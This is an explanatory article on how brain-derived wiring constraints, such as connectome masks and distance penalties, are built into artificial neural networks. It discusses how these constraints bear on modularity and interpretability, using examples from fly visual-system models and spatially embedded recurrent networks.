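# Brain-derived wiring constraints in artificial neural networks and their effect on interpretability

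## What are brain atlases, wiring costs and network modules?

Brain-derived wiring constraints are limits on the connections in an artificial neural network, based on the anatomy of brains. An artificial neural network is a program that learns a task by adjusting the strengths of the connections among many simple processing elements. In standard designs these elements have no location, so no connection is longer or needs more space or energy than another. In a brain, neurons occupy particular places, the fibres between them take up space and use energy, and most of those fibres are short. Some researchers therefore give the elements of an artificial network positions and penalize longer connections more heavily, or permit only the connections found in a measured brain.

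One reason for doing so is interpretability, the attempt to explain in human terms how a trained network arrives at its output. Brains contain modules, which are groups of neurons or regions that are densely connected to each other and sparsely connected to the rest of the brain. If brain-like constraints also produce modules in artificial networks, researchers may be able to understand such a network one part at a time.

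### Atlases and connectomes

A brain atlas divides the brain into named regions, often called parcels, and gives each a position, but it doesn't show how the regions are connected. The Schaefer atlas, for example, covers the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. According to *Divergence unveils further distinct phenotypic traits of human brain connectomics fingerprint*, its borders come from scans of 1,489 people at rest using functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, and it has ten versions with 100 to 1,000 regions.

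Other atlases put the borders elsewhere. The Glasser atlas has 180 parcels in each hemisphere and combines function with tissue structure and connectivity, whereas the Schaefer atlas relies on functional signals alone, according to *Mapping cerebral blood perfusion and its links to multi-scale brain organization*. Because the definition of a region is partly a choice, careful studies check whether their results depend on it. *General anaesthesia decreases the uniqueness of brain functional connectivity across individuals* reports that its findings held up when the researchers replaced the Schaefer parcels with the Desikan–Killiany atlas, whose regions follow anatomical landmarks.

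A connectome is a map of connections, which neuroscientists draw at more than one scale. In a region-level connectome, each parcel is one node, and the entry for two parcels estimates how strongly they connect. For living people, the estimate often comes from diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue. Water moves most easily along nerve fibres, so software can follow the likely course of a fibre bundle from one small cube of tissue to the next. Haber, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Prefrontal connectomics*, compared such maps with tracer studies in monkeys, where an injected substance travels along the fibres themselves. In monkeys, the software wrongly drew a path from the midbrain towards the frontal cortex through a large tract called the internal capsule, when the tracers showed that the fibres take a different route. It also drew the same path in humans. MRI does not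 show which way a connection runs, so researchers treat every link in a human connectome as two-way. Lengths are approximate too, since researchers often measure the straight line between two regions although fibres curve.

A neuron-level connectome comes from electron microscope images of very thin slices of tissue. Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped the whole brain of a female fruit fly, including 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses (the contact points where one neuron signals to another). This kind of map does record the direction of each connection. The team also made a region-level map of the projections between 78 regions by adding up the connections of all the neurons inside each region. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*,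 presented a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which includes 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*.

Nothing comparable exists for people. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) notes that the largest human samples measure about a cubic millimetre, a millionth of the brain. It also notes that even a perfect wiring diagram would leave out the receptors at each synapse, the ion channels that set how easily a neuron fires, and the chemicals, such as dopamine, that can change the behaviour of a whole circuit without visibly changing its structure. The diagram also lacks the working strength of each synapse, which researchers have to infer from recordings of activity. Anyone who copies a connectome into an artificial network therefore knows which units connect, but has to find most of the network's other parameters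 some other way.

### What a long connection costs

More than a century ago, the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed that nervous systems conserve space, material and time. Oldham, Fulcher and colleagues (2022) still organise the subject around his proposal in *Modeling spatial, developmental, physiological, and topological constraints on human brain connectivity*. A long fibre takes up more space, requires more material and takes signals longer to travel along.

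Space is the easiest wiring cost to see. White matter holds the long fibres, and grey matter holds most of the cell bodies. *Beyond scaling* (Werbos and Wack, 2026) cites a published result that, across 59 mammal species, white matter volume grows as grey matter volume raised to the power 1.23. Doubling the grey matter therefore brings about 2.3 times as much white matter. White matter volume is less than 7% of grey matter volume in the smallest insect-eating mammals and approaches 80% in whales and elephants.

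Fibres also use energy to carry signals. The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *Annual Research Review*. Ion channels regenerate a nerve signal at every gap in a fibre's insulation, and longer fibres have more gaps.

Wiring also delays signals. In figures that Werbos and Wack collect, signals between the two hemispheres take a few milliseconds along thick motor fibres and more than 15 milliseconds along thin prefrontal ones. A thicker fibre is faster but takes up more space, so there is a trade-off between delay and volume, but only up to a point. In the model behind *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, local wires have a best diameter, and thickening them beyond it increases both volume and delay.

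Computational work usually compresses all of this into one number, the wiring cost:

C = Σ |wᵢⱼ| × dᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between nodes i and j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and the sum runs over all connections. A connection of strength 0.5 that spans 40 millimetres adds 20 to the total, as does one of strength 2 that spans 10 millimetres. The formula approximates material and volume reasonably well, but it does not represent delay separately. Longer connections have disadvantages on computer chips too, for partly different reasons.

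### Why brains are not lattices

If minimizing wiring were the only constraint, every neuron would connect only to its nearest neighbours, and the network would be a lattice, or regular grid. Oldham and colleagues note that real connectomes have more long connections than a lattice does.

*Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections* (Kaiser and Hilgetag, 2006) measured the excess wiring. It kept all 2,402 connections among 95 areas of the macaque cortex and used a search algorithm to rearrange the areas, which reduced total wire length by up to 32%. For the roundworm *C. elegans*, the saving was 48%. Part of the macaque saving is unrealistic, because a small area cannot simply trade places with one more than twenty times its size. When the algorithm could swap only areas of nearly equal size, the saving dropped to 12.5%. *Nonoptimal component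 placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* (Hayward, Huo and colleagues, 2023) ran the same kind of test on 280 people and found an average saving of 21.6%, or 3.4% with a similar restriction on size. Even with that restriction, there was some saving in every person tested.

The extra wire mostly shortens routes. In a separate test, Kaiser and Hilgetag left the components in place and redrew the connections so that they ran mainly between neighbours. This cut the wire by as much as 90%, but a signal between distant areas then had to pass through many more intermediate stops. *Communication and wiring in the cortical connectome* (Budd and Kisvárday, 2012) describes this as a trade-off between construction cost and routing cost, and illustrates it with a toy network of 80 points around a root. Minimising wire produces a sprawling tree, while minimising path length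 produces a star with a spoke from the root to every point. Between the two, a modest amount of extra wire shortens the paths considerably.

Long connections in the brain gather at hubs, which are nodes with unusually many connections. Haber and colleagues compare hubs to airports. Anchorage is a hub for local flights within its own module, while JFK in New York connects its module to others. Losing JFK would disrupt worldwide travel more than losing an average airport.

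A network is small-world if two nodes that share a neighbour are likely to be neighbours themselves, and any node can reach any other in a few steps. A lattice can have the first property and a random network has the second, but neither has both. *Spatial small-world networks*, by Petermann and De Los Rios, adds shortcuts to a lattice, with the probability of a shortcut of length l proportional to l^(−α). It shows that the result is small-world when α is less than D + 1, where D is the number of dimensions, so in three dimensions α must be below 4. When α is between 2 and 4, the average shortcut length stays the same however large the lattice grows, and the few long shortcuts are still enough to connect distant nodes in a few steps.

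*The fractal brain* reports that about 66% of all possible connections between cortical areas exist in the macaque and about 97% in the mouse. When nearly every pair of areas has a direct link, every route is short, so calling the network "small-world" means little unless the analysis accounts for connection strengths, which can differ by a factor of a million.

Distance alone explains a good deal. Oldham and colleagues review models that add connections at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with distance, and the resulting networks contain modules. Models that also favour links between regions with similar partners tend to fit human data better. But every model the team tested was poor at reproducing the locations of features such as hubs in the brain.

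### Units, weights and penalties

An artificial neural network is made of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and passes the total through a simple function. A weight can be positive or negative, and a weight of zero is equivalent to no connection. Training means measuring the network's error (the loss) on examples and changing the weights slightly to reduce it, many thousands of times.

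In a recurrent network the units feed back into one another, so the activity at one moment depends on the activity just before:

hₜ = f(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ)

In this equation, hₜ is the list of unit activities at time t, xₜ is the input, f is the simple function, and W and U are tables of weights. W has one row and one column for every unit. A connectome has the same form, so recurrent networks are a natural place to try out brain wiring.

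Researchers can steer training by adding a penalty to the loss. L1 regularisation adds λ Σ |wᵢⱼ|, the sum of the absolute values of the weights multiplied by a constant λ that sets the penalty's strength. The pressure on a weight does not ease as the weight shrinks, so weights that contribute little to the task go to zero or very near it, leaving a sparse network. This penalty does not depend on the units' positions. A distance penalty is a version of L1 that multiplies each term by the length of the connection. Both are examples of inductive bias, meaning anything built into a network or its training that favours some solutions before the network sees any data. Since a distance penalty also removes connections, plain L1 is the obvious comparison for any claim that the spatial constraint itself is useful.

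### Structural and functional modules

Structural modularity is a property of the wiring. A network has it when groups of units connect more strongly within the group than chance predicts, and the usual score is Q:

Q = (1/2m) Σ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m] δ(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j. The degree kᵢ is the total strength of unit i's connections, and m is the total strength of all connections in the network, with each counted once. kᵢkⱼ/2m is the expected strength between i and j if connections were placed at random but every unit kept its degree. δ(cᵢ, cⱼ) is 1 when the two units belong to the same group and 0 otherwise, so only pairs within a group count.

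Suppose a network has four units, A, B, C and D, and its only connections are between A and B and between C and D, each with strength 1. Then m = 2, every degree is 1, and the expected strength for any pair is 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. Suppose also that A and B form one group and C and D form the other. The sum runs over ordered pairs and includes each unit paired with itself, so the first group contributes 0.75 for A with B, 0.75 for B with A, and −0.25 each for A with A and B with B, for a total of 1. The second group also contributes 1, so Q = 2/4 = 0.5. If all four units are in a single group, Q is 0. If A is grouped with C and B with D, Q is −0.5.

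The two pairs in this example are completely separate, yet Q is only 0.5. For n equal groups with no links between them, Q is 1 − 1/n, so ten such groups would reach 0.9. A difference in Q between two networks may therefore partly reflect the number of groups. Software also normally searches for the grouping with the highest Q, which produces a positive score even in many random networks. A fair test compares the trained network with shuffled versions of itself in which every unit keeps its number of inputs and outputs (degree-preserving rewiring). The formula above also assumes positive, two-way connections, so researchers often ignore the signs of the weights and average the two directions when they apply it to artificial networks.

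A network has functional modules when different groups of its units do different jobs. Suppose that a network has learned both to add numbers and to name colours. It has functional modules if disabling one group of units ruins only the addition and disabling another ruins only the colour naming. Finding this out takes an experiment on the running network, because it cannot be read off the weights alone. The two kinds of module need not coincide.

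### What interpretability researchers look for

Interpretability researchers want to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its internal workings, partly so that they can predict what it will do in untested situations. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe one branch, mechanistic interpretability, as building explanations up from features, which are internal representations with a recognisable meaning, such as an edge in an image or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Weights connect features into circuits, small subnetworks that each account for one behaviour of the model, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

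Researchers often use activation patching to find out whether a unit belongs to a circuit. They run a language model on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and store its internal activity. They then run it on a matching sentence about the Colosseum, but overwrite one unit's activity with the stored value. If the model now answers that the Colosseum is in Paris, that unit helps cause the answer. If the answer doesn't change, the unit probably matters little for this sentence, or other units can compensate for it.

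Superposition is a main obstacle to interpretability. A network can store more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units in overlapping patterns, which works tolerably well when few features are active at once. A single unit then responds to several unrelated things, so a label based on any one of them will be misleading.

Modules would help most by shrinking the search. A hundred units form 4,950 pairs. If they split into ten modules of ten, only 450 of those pairs lie inside a module, and a researcher who understood each module could treat the remaining links as a short list of messages between modules. The hope under examination is that a network that splits into modules can be understood one module at a time. This requires that the modules do separable jobs and that little of importance passes between them. Each module must also be understandable on its own,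 which superposition inside it could prevent. Biology gives some reason for caution. Neuroscientists have had the wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, an animal with about 300 neurons, for decades, but as He and colleagues note, the diagram alone was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

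## How do neuroscientists build a measured wiring diagram into a network?

A connectome and the weights of a recurrent network are tables of the same form, so it is easy to copy a connectome into a network. Researchers then decide how much of the copied table can change during training. Most people who build these models are neuroscientists who want to explain how a brain produces its activity. They judge a model mainly by how closely it resembles the brain, and less by its task scores.

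Consider a network of 100 units with 10,000 possible connections, of which the connectome contains 1,000. Suppose that the units belong to five cell types. Under four common approaches, training can change very different amounts of the network:

| What the measured data determine | Numbers that training can change inside the network |
|---|---|
| Every weight; only a separate readout learns | 0 |
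| Which units connect, and relative strengths; each pair of cell types shares one scale factor | 25 at most |
| Which units connect; every connection has its own weight | 1,000 |
| The starting weights only | 10,000 |

### Fixed weights and a trained readout

The strictest approach is reservoir computing, in which the weights of the recurrent network (the reservoir) stay fixed throughout. An input triggers activity that circulates through the reservoir, and a linear model (the readout) learns to convert the activity of some of the units into an answer. Because the reservoir mixes recent inputs in many nonlinear combinations, the readout can separate signals that a linear model of the raw inputs could not.

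*Connectome-based reservoir computing with the conn2res toolbox* (Suárez, Mihalik and colleagues, 2024) presents free software that turns a connectome into a reservoir. In one example, the connectome came from diffusion MRI of 66 people. The team fed two varying signals into randomly chosen visual regions and connected the readout to regions that handle touch and movement. They trained the readout to identify which signal was higher on average, using 70% of 1,000 trials, and tested it on the rest.

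Researchers also have to choose the network's spectral radius, which diffusion MRI does not measure. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which activity grows or shrinks from one step to the next, and researchers set it by multiplying the whole weight table by a constant. Activity fades when the spectral radius is below 1 and can become chaotic when it is above 1. The best value depended on the task, even though the pattern of connections was the same in every run. With one common type of unit, accuracy on the averaging task fell as the spectral radius rose past 1, but accuracy rose on a second task, in which a cue indicated which of two comparisons to make.

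Suárez and colleagues also used one person's connectome to compare parts of the brain. They again sent the signals in through visual regions, but trained a separate readout on each of the other large groups of regions. Accuracy differed clearly between the groups and was highest for the regions that handle touch and movement and for the default mode network, which is most active during rest. The reservoir was the same each time, so the difference depended on which regions the readout used.

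Therianos (2026), in *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome*, applied the fixed-weight approach to individual neurons. The model contains 2,825 neurons of a fruit fly larva, each of which can reach every other through a chain of connections. Therianos did not fit parameters for individual neurons, to find out which properties of the activity come from the exact wiring and which would remain if the wiring were shuffled.

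### Masks and starting weights

A looser approach copies only the pattern of connections. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, writes the rule as:

W = M ⊙ W̃

M is the connectivity mask, a table with a 1 wherever the connectome has a connection and a 0 everywhere else. W̃ is a table of adjustable weights, and ⊙ multiplies the matching entries of the two tables. Suppose the first row of M is (0, 1, 0) and the first row of W̃ is (0.4, −0.7, 0.2). The first row of W = M ⊙ W̃ is then (0, −0.7, 0), so the first unit receives input only from the second. Training can change the −0.7 to any other value, including a positive one, but it cannot create a connection where M has a 0, because changing W̃ there has no effect on the network's output.

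A mask restricts a network more when the connectome is sparser. Nearly every pair of cortical areas in the mouse has a direct link, so a mask copied from that connectome would remove almost no connections. At the level of regions, the measured strengths of connections therefore matter more than which connections exist. *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence* (Wang, 2026) describes a model of the macaque cortex that learned to compare two shapes across a delay and use an eye movement to signal whether they matched. After training, the average weights between areas still reflected the strengths that anatomists had measured.

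According to Wang, another advantage of connectome-based models is that each area has a known counterpart in the brain from the start. With an ordinary vision network, researchers have to match layers to brain areas by finding the best fit between their activities, and the resulting order of layers correlates only moderately (about 0.6) with the areas' anatomical order.

The loosest approach uses measured data only to set the network's starting weights. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) uses MICrONS, a dataset from the visual cortex of a mouse that combines recordings of neurons in the living animal with electron microscope images of the same tissue. The team took nearly 12,000 neurons that appear in both and calculated how closely the activity of each pair rose and fell together. They derived the initial weights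 from these correlations, so the weights reflect the wiring only indirectly.

This procedure doesn't keep weights near their starting values, but those values can still determine whether training succeeds. When Shakiba and colleagues allowed only positive recurrent weights, networks with random starting weights did little better than chance on all three tasks. Networks initialized from the measured activity kept high accuracy.

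### The fly visual system model

The best-known model of this kind uses a mask in which neurons of the same type share parameters. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) asked whether a circuit's wiring and task are enough to predict what its neurons do. They chose the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects visual motion, because other laboratories had already recorded from many of its cells.

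The team first assembled the wiring. The facets of a fly's eye form a hexagonal grid, and behind each facet is a column of neurons with much the same cell types and connections as its neighbours. The team combined partial reconstructions, which covered 1,801 neurons, into a standard pattern and repeated it over 721 columns. The resulting wiring diagram has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and 1,513,231 connections. The diagram is idealised because no one had traced all of those neurons in a single animal.

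The second step was to describe how each neuron behaves:

τ dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ) + Vʳᵉˢᵗ + eᵢ

Vᵢ is the voltage of neuron i. Without input, it returns to the resting value Vʳᵉˢᵗ at a speed set by the time constant τ. The sum is the total signal from other neurons, where f is zero below a threshold voltage and rises in a straight line above it. The last term, eᵢ, is the signal from incoming light, which only the photoreceptors receive.

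Each weight is a product of three numbers:

wᵢⱼ = (strength of one synapse) × (sign) × (number of synapses)

The number of synapses comes from the electron microscope images. The sign is positive if the connection excites the receiving neuron and negative if it inhibits it, and it comes mainly from data on the transmitters and receptors that each cell type makes. For a minority of types, the team had no such data and made a plausible guess. Only the strength per synapse is learned in training, and it is the same for all connections from one cell type to another. For example, ten synapses from a cell of type Mi1 to one of type T4 are always twice as strong as five, but ten synapses from a Tm3 cell to a T4 cell can have a different strength.

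This leaves 734 trainable parameters: 604 synapse strengths, 65 time constants and 65 resting voltages. The last two counts are both 65 because the team modelled one very large cell type, CT1, as two separate parts.

Lappalainen and colleagues show how each constraint reduces the number of parameters. An unrestricted recurrent network of this size would have about 2.2 billion. Repeating the same pattern in every column cuts this to about 3 million, and allowing connections only between nearby columns cuts it to about 385,000. Keeping only the pairs of cell types that connect in the fly leaves about 55,000, and taking relative connection strengths from the synapse counts leaves 734. The assumption that the columns are alike therefore removes nearly all of the parameters, while the measured connections account for the final reduction from about 385,000 to 734, a factor of about 500.

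In the third step, the team trained the model on clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film for which the true motion at every point of the image is known. A second network, the decoder, estimated the direction and speed of movement across the image from the activity of 34 cell types. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past. Because the decoder received only current activity, the fly network had to make that comparison. According to *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), the decoder has 7,427 parameters, ten times as many as the fly network.

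Training adjusted both networks together to reduce the error in the reported motion. It used no recordings of neurons. The team trained 50 models this way, all with the same wiring but different final parameters.

### Comparing the model with recordings

Lappalainen and colleagues trained their models without neural data, so they could test them against published recordings. They presented the models with the kinds of stimuli that experimenters had shown to flies and compared the responses with the results of 26 studies.

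Some visual neurons respond more strongly when light increases (ON cells) and others when it decreases (OFF cells). Experiments had established the preference of 32 of the modeled cell types. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the model with the lowest task error was right for 30. However, models with the real wiring and random values for the other parameters also predicted the preferences well. The preferences therefore depend mostly on the wiring and on which connections excite and which inhibit, and training on motion adds little.

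Direction preference is a harder test for the models. T4 and T5 cells are the first neurons in the fly's visual pathway that respond more to movement in one direction than in the opposite one. T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark edges, and each has four subtypes for four directions. The models reproduced the difference between T4 and T5 and correctly showed no direction preference in the cells that provide their input. Models with random parameters did badly on this test, so this result did require training.

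The best-performing group of models also developed a mechanism that experimenters had found in T4 cells, in which fast excitation combines with delayed inhibition from a neighbouring position. The two directions of movement produce different responses mainly because inhibition from Mi4 cells arrives at different times. The models made some errors, such as giving Tm4, an input to T5 cells, a response to brief flashes with the wrong sign.

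Other versions of the model had less information about the wiring. Those given only a list of which cell types connect predicted activity poorly. Those given the connections between individual cells, but not the synapse counts, could predict how selective a cell was for direction but not which direction it preferred. Merging all excitatory types into one group and all inhibitory types into another made the predictions about as poor as those of the models with random parameters.

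The models also make predictions that nobody could read from the wiring diagram alone. A cell needs unevenly placed inputs from several columns to detect direction. Nineteen cell types have such inputs, but the models predicted that only 12 of them are direction-selective. Five of the types identified as possible detectors of moving bright edges were not known to have this property, so experimenters can test those predictions.

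Later tests were less favourable. Dhawan examined the preferred directions of all eight T4 and T5 subtypes in all 50 models. Of these 400 directions, 190 were within 45 degrees of the true one, compared with about 100 expected by chance. The ten models that the release ranks best did better, with 51 of 80. *FlyHack* also tested the models on a known illusion, in which a stationary pattern of brightness gradients makes flies turn. This turning depends heavily on T4 and T5 cells. Before running the test, Dhawan predicted that the output of at least 35 of the 50 models would match the direction in which flies turn. Only three models matched it for one version of the pattern, and three others for the second version.

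The biological wiring did not make the model especially good at its task either. Dhawan compared the ten top-ranked models with ordinary convolutional networks (which scan an image with small repeated filters) that had the same total number of parameters. On a common set of clips, the average error was 1,133 for the fly models and 1,099 for the ordinary networks, while predicting no motion anywhere gave an error of 1,210. The gap between the networks is weak evidence about the connectome because they differ in much more than wiring, and a slightly higher error matters little in a model meant to explain a fly.

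### Why the same wiring can produce different activity

The 50 fly models have identical wiring and perform about equally well, yet they don't all work in the same way. Lappalainen and colleagues found three groups of models when they looked at T4c, the cell subtype that prefers upward motion in real flies. T4c cells preferred upward motion in one group, preferred downward motion in another, and had no preference in the third. The groups' average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. The group that matched real flies had the lowest error, but it was less than half a percent lower than that of the group with the opposite preference.

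Networks without biological wiring have the same ambiguity. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks and found that networks with similar performance can have very different internal solutions. The fly models show that constraining a network with a connectome as well as a task reduces this variety but does not eliminate it.

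The same wiring diagram can produce different activity depending on each neuron's gain, g, which is how strongly the neuron responds to a given input. A connectome does not record gain. Suppose that a neuron excites itself through a connection of measured strength 0.9, and that its activity is multiplied by 0.9g at each step. If g is 1, about 35% of the activity remains after ten steps. If g is 1.1, about 90% remains, so the neuron can hold a memory for much longer. If g is 1.2, the activity more than doubles.

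In a whole network, every neuron has a gain and a bias, which is a constant added to its input:

hₜ = f(G W hₜ₋₁ + b)

G contains the gains and b contains the biases. Each gain multiplies one row of the weight table W, so the network's activity depends on both G and W. Networks with the same W can store a memory, lose it immediately or oscillate, depending on values that an electron microscope does not show.

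In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how much of this uncertainty recordings can remove. In each test, one network, the teacher, stood in for a brain. A second network, the student, had the same wiring as the teacher but not its gains, biases or other single-neuron properties. They trained the student to match the activity of a few "recorded" neurons in the teacher, then compared the two networks on the unrecorded neurons. Two of the teachers used real connectomes, one from the circuit that controls movement in the fly larva and one from the adult fly's head-direction system, which tracks where the animal is facing.

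Given recordings from a few neurons, the student predicted the activity of the others far better than chance. The number of recorded neurons it needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it, and not on the size of the network. Without the teacher's wiring, the student could not predict the rest from a few neurons.

The difference is partly that known wiring leaves fewer parameters to find. A network of 1,000 neurons has 1,000 gains and 1,000 biases to fit, plus a million possible weights if the wiring is unknown. The recorded neurons also receive input from unrecorded ones through connections of known strength, so their activity carries information about the rest of the network. If the whole population follows only a few shared patterns, a few well-placed recordings can identify them. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar also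 derived a way to estimate which neurons would be most useful to record next.

The T4c cells in the fly model illustrate this. Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cell types that inhibit T4 cells, had reversed preferences for light and dark between the group of models in which T4c preferred upward motion and the group in which it preferred downward motion. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the models in which T4c preferred upward motion, as measured in flies, these models also had the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

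However, a teacher and its student obey the same equations, while a real neuron is more complicated than any unit in these models. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, shows how this difference can matter in a model of the mushroom body, the part of a fly's brain that learns to associate smells with reward or punishment. Liu kept the measured synapse counts fixed and tried 200 combinations of values for seven quantities that the connectome leaves open. The model learned the task to at least 80% accuracy with 95 of them. Liu then used published imaging to estimate one open quantity, the share of active cells that belong to a particular subtype, at about 44%. The model failed to learn at that value. Since real flies do learn, Liu concludes that the model is missing something and that its failure is not evidence against the fly's wiring.

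Sparse wiring also reduces the uncertainty. Lappalainen and colleagues trained small artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, used them as stand-ins for brains, and built copies from their wiring alone. The activity of matching neurons had a median correlation of 0.85 when 10% of the possible connections existed, but 0.38 when 80% did. When the copies also had rough estimates of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. In the fly, synapse counts provide part of this information because they indicate relative strengths within a pair of cell types.

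Researchers could also narrow the possibilities by measuring the missing properties in the tissue. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) proposes adding molecular labels to electron microscope images and estimating the strength and speed of each connection from the labeled images. Researchers could then simulate the circuit they had imaged, with less fitting.

The measured wiring is itself uncertain. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares nine versions of the fly's head-direction circuit. Four come from different flies, and five are alternative reconstructions of the same animals, made with different software or amounts of proofreading. The differences between reconstructions can be as large as those between individuals, and large enough that a model trained on one version fails when moved to another.

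For interpretability, the main advantage of these models is that their parts correspond to named cell types. A researcher can switch off the T4 cells in the model and compare the result with an experiment on flies. But an explanation of one trained model may not hold for another. When Dhawan silenced the output of all T4 and T5 cells, 40 of the 50 models reproduced their normal response to at most two of eight test clips, while two models reproduced theirs to at least six. Dhawan also searched each model for a small set of cell types that would preserve its direction selectivity, and found one in 25 of the 50. Every successful set included Mi1, but much of the rest varied between models.

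### A mask does not charge for distance

The mask M has a 1 for every connection, whether it joins neighbouring neurons or crosses the whole brain, so it doesn't encode length. Short connections are common in the brain that supplied the mask, and the network inherits many of them. However, training doesn't penalize strengthening a long connection any more than strengthening a short one.

Neurons in the fly model have positions, and the distance between two columns determines which synapse count applies to a pair of cells. But the training objective contains only the error in the model's motion estimates and a term that keeps activity within a reasonable range, so the model has a spatial embedding but no wiring cost. Suárez and colleagues point out that the models in conn2res ignore spatial embedding, and suggest adding signal delays proportional to each connection's length.

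Researchers who want connection length to influence learning have to add a separate term for it. In one version of their model, Shakiba and colleagues added the distance penalty λ‖W ⊙ D‖ to the training loss, where D contains the measured distances between the recorded neurons.

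## Does a penalty on connection length make a network modular?

Shakiba and colleagues added a distance penalty, the simplest way to make connection length matter during training. Networks trained with this penalty have usually scored higher on structural modularity than networks trained with L1 regularisation. However, L1 also produces some modularity, and networks whose units have no positions can become modular if their task has separable parts.

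### From L1 to a distance penalty

Multiplying each term of the L1 penalty by the length of its connection turns it into a distance penalty:

λ Σ dᵢⱼ |wᵢⱼ|

The sum is the wiring cost from the first section. Training now reduces both the task error and the wiring cost, and λ sets how much extra error is acceptable for a given reduction in wiring cost.

Suppose four units sit on a line at positions 0, 1, 10 and 11, and λ is 1. A weight of 0.5 between the units at 0 and 1 adds 0.5 to the loss, while the same weight between the units at 0 and 10 adds 5. Under L1, both would add 0.5. As a weight shrinks, the penalty falls at a rate of λdᵢⱼ, which is 1 for the short link and 10 for the long one. Training therefore pushes ten times harder against the long link, which survives only if it is correspondingly more useful for the task.

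Suppose all six pairs start with a weight of 0.5. The penalty is then 21, and the four links across the gap account for 20 of it. If the task does not need those four, training removes them and leaves two separate pairs, the arrangement that had a Q of 0.5 in the earlier example. If the two sides have to exchange information, sharing one long link reduces the penalty. Direct links from 0 to 10 and from 1 to 11, each with a weight of 0.5, add 10 to the penalty, while a chain from 0 to 1 to 10 to 11 with the same weights adds 5.5. The chain is slower and passes on a weaker signal, so whether the lower penalty is worthwhile depends on the task.

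The gap in this example makes the outcome easy to guess, but researchers usually space the units evenly. Even spacing creates no natural borders between groups, but the network can still have a high Q. Suppose 100 units sit evenly around a circle and each connects only to its two neighbours, with equal weights. Cutting the circle into ten arcs of ten units gives a Q of 0.8. A high Q after training with a distance penalty may therefore mean only that the connections are short.

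The penalty has several variants. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies it to a feedforward network, in which signals pass from one layer of units to the next. Each unit's position on a plane is given by its layer and its place within that layer. The method replaces |w| with log(|w| + 1), which pushes a weight of 1 toward zero about half as hard as a weight near zero, so small weights disappear while large ones shrink more slowly. In BIMT, a method from *Seeing is Believing* (2023), one parameter controls how much distance counts, and setting it to zero gives plain L1.

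Most of these methods don't let training move the units freely. If they did, training could reduce the penalty to zero by moving every unit to the same point. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) avoided this collapse by making distance useful. In their networks, a signal takes longer to reach a more distant unit, and a network can use these delays to combine sounds that arrive at different times. They also used the penalty only to update the weights, not the positions.

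### Spatially embedded recurrent networks

The best-known network with a distance penalty is the spatially embedded recurrent neural network, or seRNN. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues introduced it in 2023 in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) describes it as a very simplified model of the brain that developed some key characteristics of human brains under physical constraints. The penalty has three factors:

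λ‖W ⊙ D ⊙ C‖

W contains the recurrent weights, D the distances and C the communicability of each pair of units. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the products. The penalty is therefore largest for strong, long connections between units that communicate easily.

Communicability counts indirect routes as well as direct ones. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, write it as a sum over routes of every length:

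C = e^A = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

A is a table of connection strengths, and I has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each entry of A² adds up all two-step routes between a pair of units, counting each route as the product of its two connection strengths. A³ does the same for three-step routes, and so on. The divisors grow with route length, so longer routes count less.

The seRNN uses a normalised version, C = exp(S^(−1/2) W S^(−1/2)), where S is a diagonal matrix of each unit's total connection strength. The normalisation divides each weight by the square root of the product of the two connected units' totals, so that a few very large weights don't dominate the result.

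For example, consider two triangles of units joined by a single link, the bridge, with every connection at strength 1. Communicability is 0.57 or 0.64 between two units in the same triangle and 0.38 between the two units joined by the bridge. It is higher within a triangle partly because the third unit provides a second route between the other two, while the bridge is the only route between its two units. At equal length, the penalty on the bridge is therefore 33 to 40% smaller than on a link inside a triangle. D increases the penalty on long links, but C reduces it for a link that is the only route between two groups, which may help a few long connections survive.

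C also changes during training, while D stays the same. Removing one connection alters the routes between many pairs of units, which changes the penalty on the connections between them.

### What the seRNN experiments found

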